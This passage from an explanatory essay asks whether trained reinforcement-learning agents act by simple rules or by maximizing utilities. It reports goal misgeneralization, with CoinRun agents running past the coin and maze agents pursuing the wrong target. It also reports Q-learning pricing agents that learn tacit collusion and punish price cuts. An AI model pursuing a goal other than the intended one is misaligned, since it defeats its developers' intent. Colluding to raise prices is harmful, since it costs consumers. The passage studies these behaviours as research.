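According to that paper, earlier work showed that decision trees can learn complex policies despite being simpler than neural networks. But a tree can earn as much reward as a network without predicting its actions. In the room with the balloon, a network might go up three squares and then right, while its tree goes right and then up. Both reach the balloon in six moves, but the tree correctly predicts only three of the network's moves.

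The size of the tree matters too. A fast-and-frugal tree can reach a decision at every question, whereas a distilled tree may need many branches. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network picks a move without any search, so it is literally a device, but describing it as one takes a long list of numbers, while "It wants to win at Go" is far shorter. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes distilled trees step by step. If a network's actions remain predictable after most of the branches are gone, that is good evidence for a simple rule.

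Simple rules can also help during training. Lichtenberg and Şimşek trained a Tetris-playing program with their penalty, which pulls weights toward each other. The program adds up weighted features of the board and makes the move with the highest total. When the directions of the features were known, the penalty led to better play than ridge regression or the lasso. Equal weights served as a starting point for learning, but the trained program still maximizes a weighted sum, so the result doesn't show that tallying would predict its moves.

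### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

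The simple rule "go right" seems to describe the trained agent's behaviour well. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The rule does about as well as the agent at getting coins, but these scores don't measure how often it predicts the agent's next move, for example when an enemy is in the way.

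The same behaviour fits a utility function that rewards distance to the right. An agent that maximized this utility would also run past the coin, and it would avoid enemies because dying ends its progress. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent this way, as capable but pursuing a different goal from the one in its training reward. To test whether that goal was moving right or reaching the wall at the end of the level, they made the wall passable. An agent that valued reaching the wall should stay there, but the agent continued through it in all 114 cases. The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest at the wall, so the agent's actions didn't maximize them.

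Passing through the wall fits both the rule and the utility for distance. An experimenter could separate them with a level where the only way forward starts with a few steps to the left. The mazes in the same study come closer to such a test. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese, and the agent still went to the corner. Paths through a maze often lead away from the destination for a while, so a goal ("be in the corner") describes this behavior more briefly than a rule about directions.

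In another maze experiment, an agent trained to go to a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The two cues, colour and shape, had been equally valid in training, so cue validity could not have predicted the preference for colour. A lexicographic rule that checks colour first predicts the choice, but so does a weighted sum that gives colour more weight.

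Langosco and colleagues also applied the agent-or-device test to policies in a small grid world. The estimated probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that headed for the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a single route and got stuck elsewhere. They could not run the test on CoinRun because the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

The agents went for the coin much more reliably when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere in a level. A description fitted to one agent may therefore fail for another whose training differed only slightly.

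### Looking ahead in chess

Game-playing networks provide the clearest evidence of planning. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, suggests a move after processing the board once. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether it relies only on simple heuristics or also computes future moves. They trained a small model, called a probe, on the network's internal activity. In positions where Leela finds a single best line of play, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

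A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Jenner and colleagues also tested for causal effects. They found that activity on the squares of future moves was unusually important for the network's output, and that parts of the network carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies planning in a box-pushing game.

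These results show that Leela does more than react to the current position. They don't show that it is a maximizer, because a player can look two turns ahead and still judge the resulting position by a rule of thumb. Jenner and colleagues claim only an existence proof of look-ahead, and the future moves were crucial only in certain positions.

### Pricing programs that punish

Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, makes the difference between maximizing and maximizing correctly easy to see. The agent keeps a table with an estimate of the total future profit from each price p in each state s, and updates it after every period:

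new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s′ is the next state, α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight of future profit. Apart from random exploration, which fades during training, the agent always charges the price with the highest estimate. This maximizes profit only if the estimates are right.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such agents compete with 15 possible prices each. Each agent chose its price based on both prices from the previous period, which gives 225 possible states. Without communicating, the agents eventually earned on average about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over the competitive outcome. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut the other for a period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.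 Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Agents without memory, or with little concern for future profit, earned much less of the extra profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to reward cooperation and punish deviations, as in some equilibria of repeated games.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the pattern with 1,024 pairs of agents, then turned learning off and tested whether the pattern was a strategy.

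| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level | The other cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, as after an undercut |
| Pair each agent with one that cooperates until undercut, then prices competitively for good | 77% undercut it within four periods |
| Pair agents from different training runs | Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from competitive to monopoly |
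| Calculate the best possible reply to the partner's fixed policy | It earned 17.5% more on average; 124 of 2,048 agents already played it |

They attribute the return to high prices to the structure of the tables. Once learning stops, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. In 89% of pairs, every state led to the same end point, so prices would return there after any disturbance. Training does matter, since trained pairs returned to their original prices 99% of the time, compared with 70% for pairs of random tables.

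Calvano and colleagues had argued against such a mechanical reading because both agents lowered their prices further after a small forced cut. That would be odd if prices were merely returning to their resting level, but it makes sense as punishment. The fall in price after a forced increase weakens this argument, although a strategy could in principle punish any deviation, including an increase.

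The two studies also disagree about how close the agents come to maximizing profit. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their runs both agents played a best response along the prices they had settled on, with an average loss of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference mainly to what each team checked. They confirmed in 92% of pairs that a single undercut doesn't pay, but found that a longer plan that anticipates the partner's reactions does. They trained most of their agents for a fixed two million steps. When they trained five pairs until the policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues did, the possible gain fell to 10.4%, so incomplete training explains part of the gap.

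Other work also points to incomplete learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites research by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin that traces high prices to imperfect exploration, and a study by Karsten Hansen and others in which algorithms that could not punish rivals still reached high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows theoretically that three kinds of policy can sustain high prices, including one, naive collusion, that does not involve reward and punishment as the other two do. According to *Artificial Collusion*, Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and the first alternative pricing rule tested outperformed it. Neural-network agents may behave differently. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), they learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning in some runs.

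In 60% of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs of agents, prices settled at constant values, so the rule "charge the same price as last time" predicts every later move as long as nothing disturbs the market. After a disturbance, neither this rule nor profit maximization predicts well. The agents' reactions to a rival's price had an average correlation of only 0.18 with the most profitable immediate reply, and a map of their responses looked like random speckle. An accurate description of such an agent may require its whole table.

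### An experiment that would decide

Distillation studies fit rules to trained agents, and tests of goal-directedness fit utilities to them. A decisive experiment would fit both to the same agents and compare their predictions in situations that neither had used. The room with the balloon shows which situations would be informative:

| Change to the room | "Right to the wall, then up" | Utility for the top right corner | Utility for the balloon |
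|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches the balloon | Reaches the balloon | Reaches the balloon |
| The balloon moves to the top left | Top right corner | Top right corner | Top left corner |
| A barrier blocks the way right and up | Gets stuck | Goes around | Goes around |

The researchers would train many agents, some with a fixed balloon and some with a moving one, and then turn learning off. Training would include barriers, but in different places from the tests, so that unfamiliarity with barriers couldn't explain why an agent gets stuck. Using each agent's actions in ordinary rooms, they would fit decision trees of several sizes and softmax policies for several utilities, each with an error rate. The utilities would depend on where the agent ends up, not on its actions. They would also train a large network to imitate each agent, to estimate how predictable its actions are.

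Each model would be scored by its deviance on the agent's individual moves, with separate results for ordinary rooms, moved balloons and barriers. If a tree with a few questions predicted the moves at barriers as well as the best utility function did, the simple rule would be the better description. If only a very large tree could match the utility function, the agent would be closer to a maximizer, though possibly of something other than its training reward. If the tree and the utility function both failed at barriers but the imitating network succeeded, the agent would resemble the pricing agents, whose policies follow neither a short rule nor a sensible goal away from their usual path.
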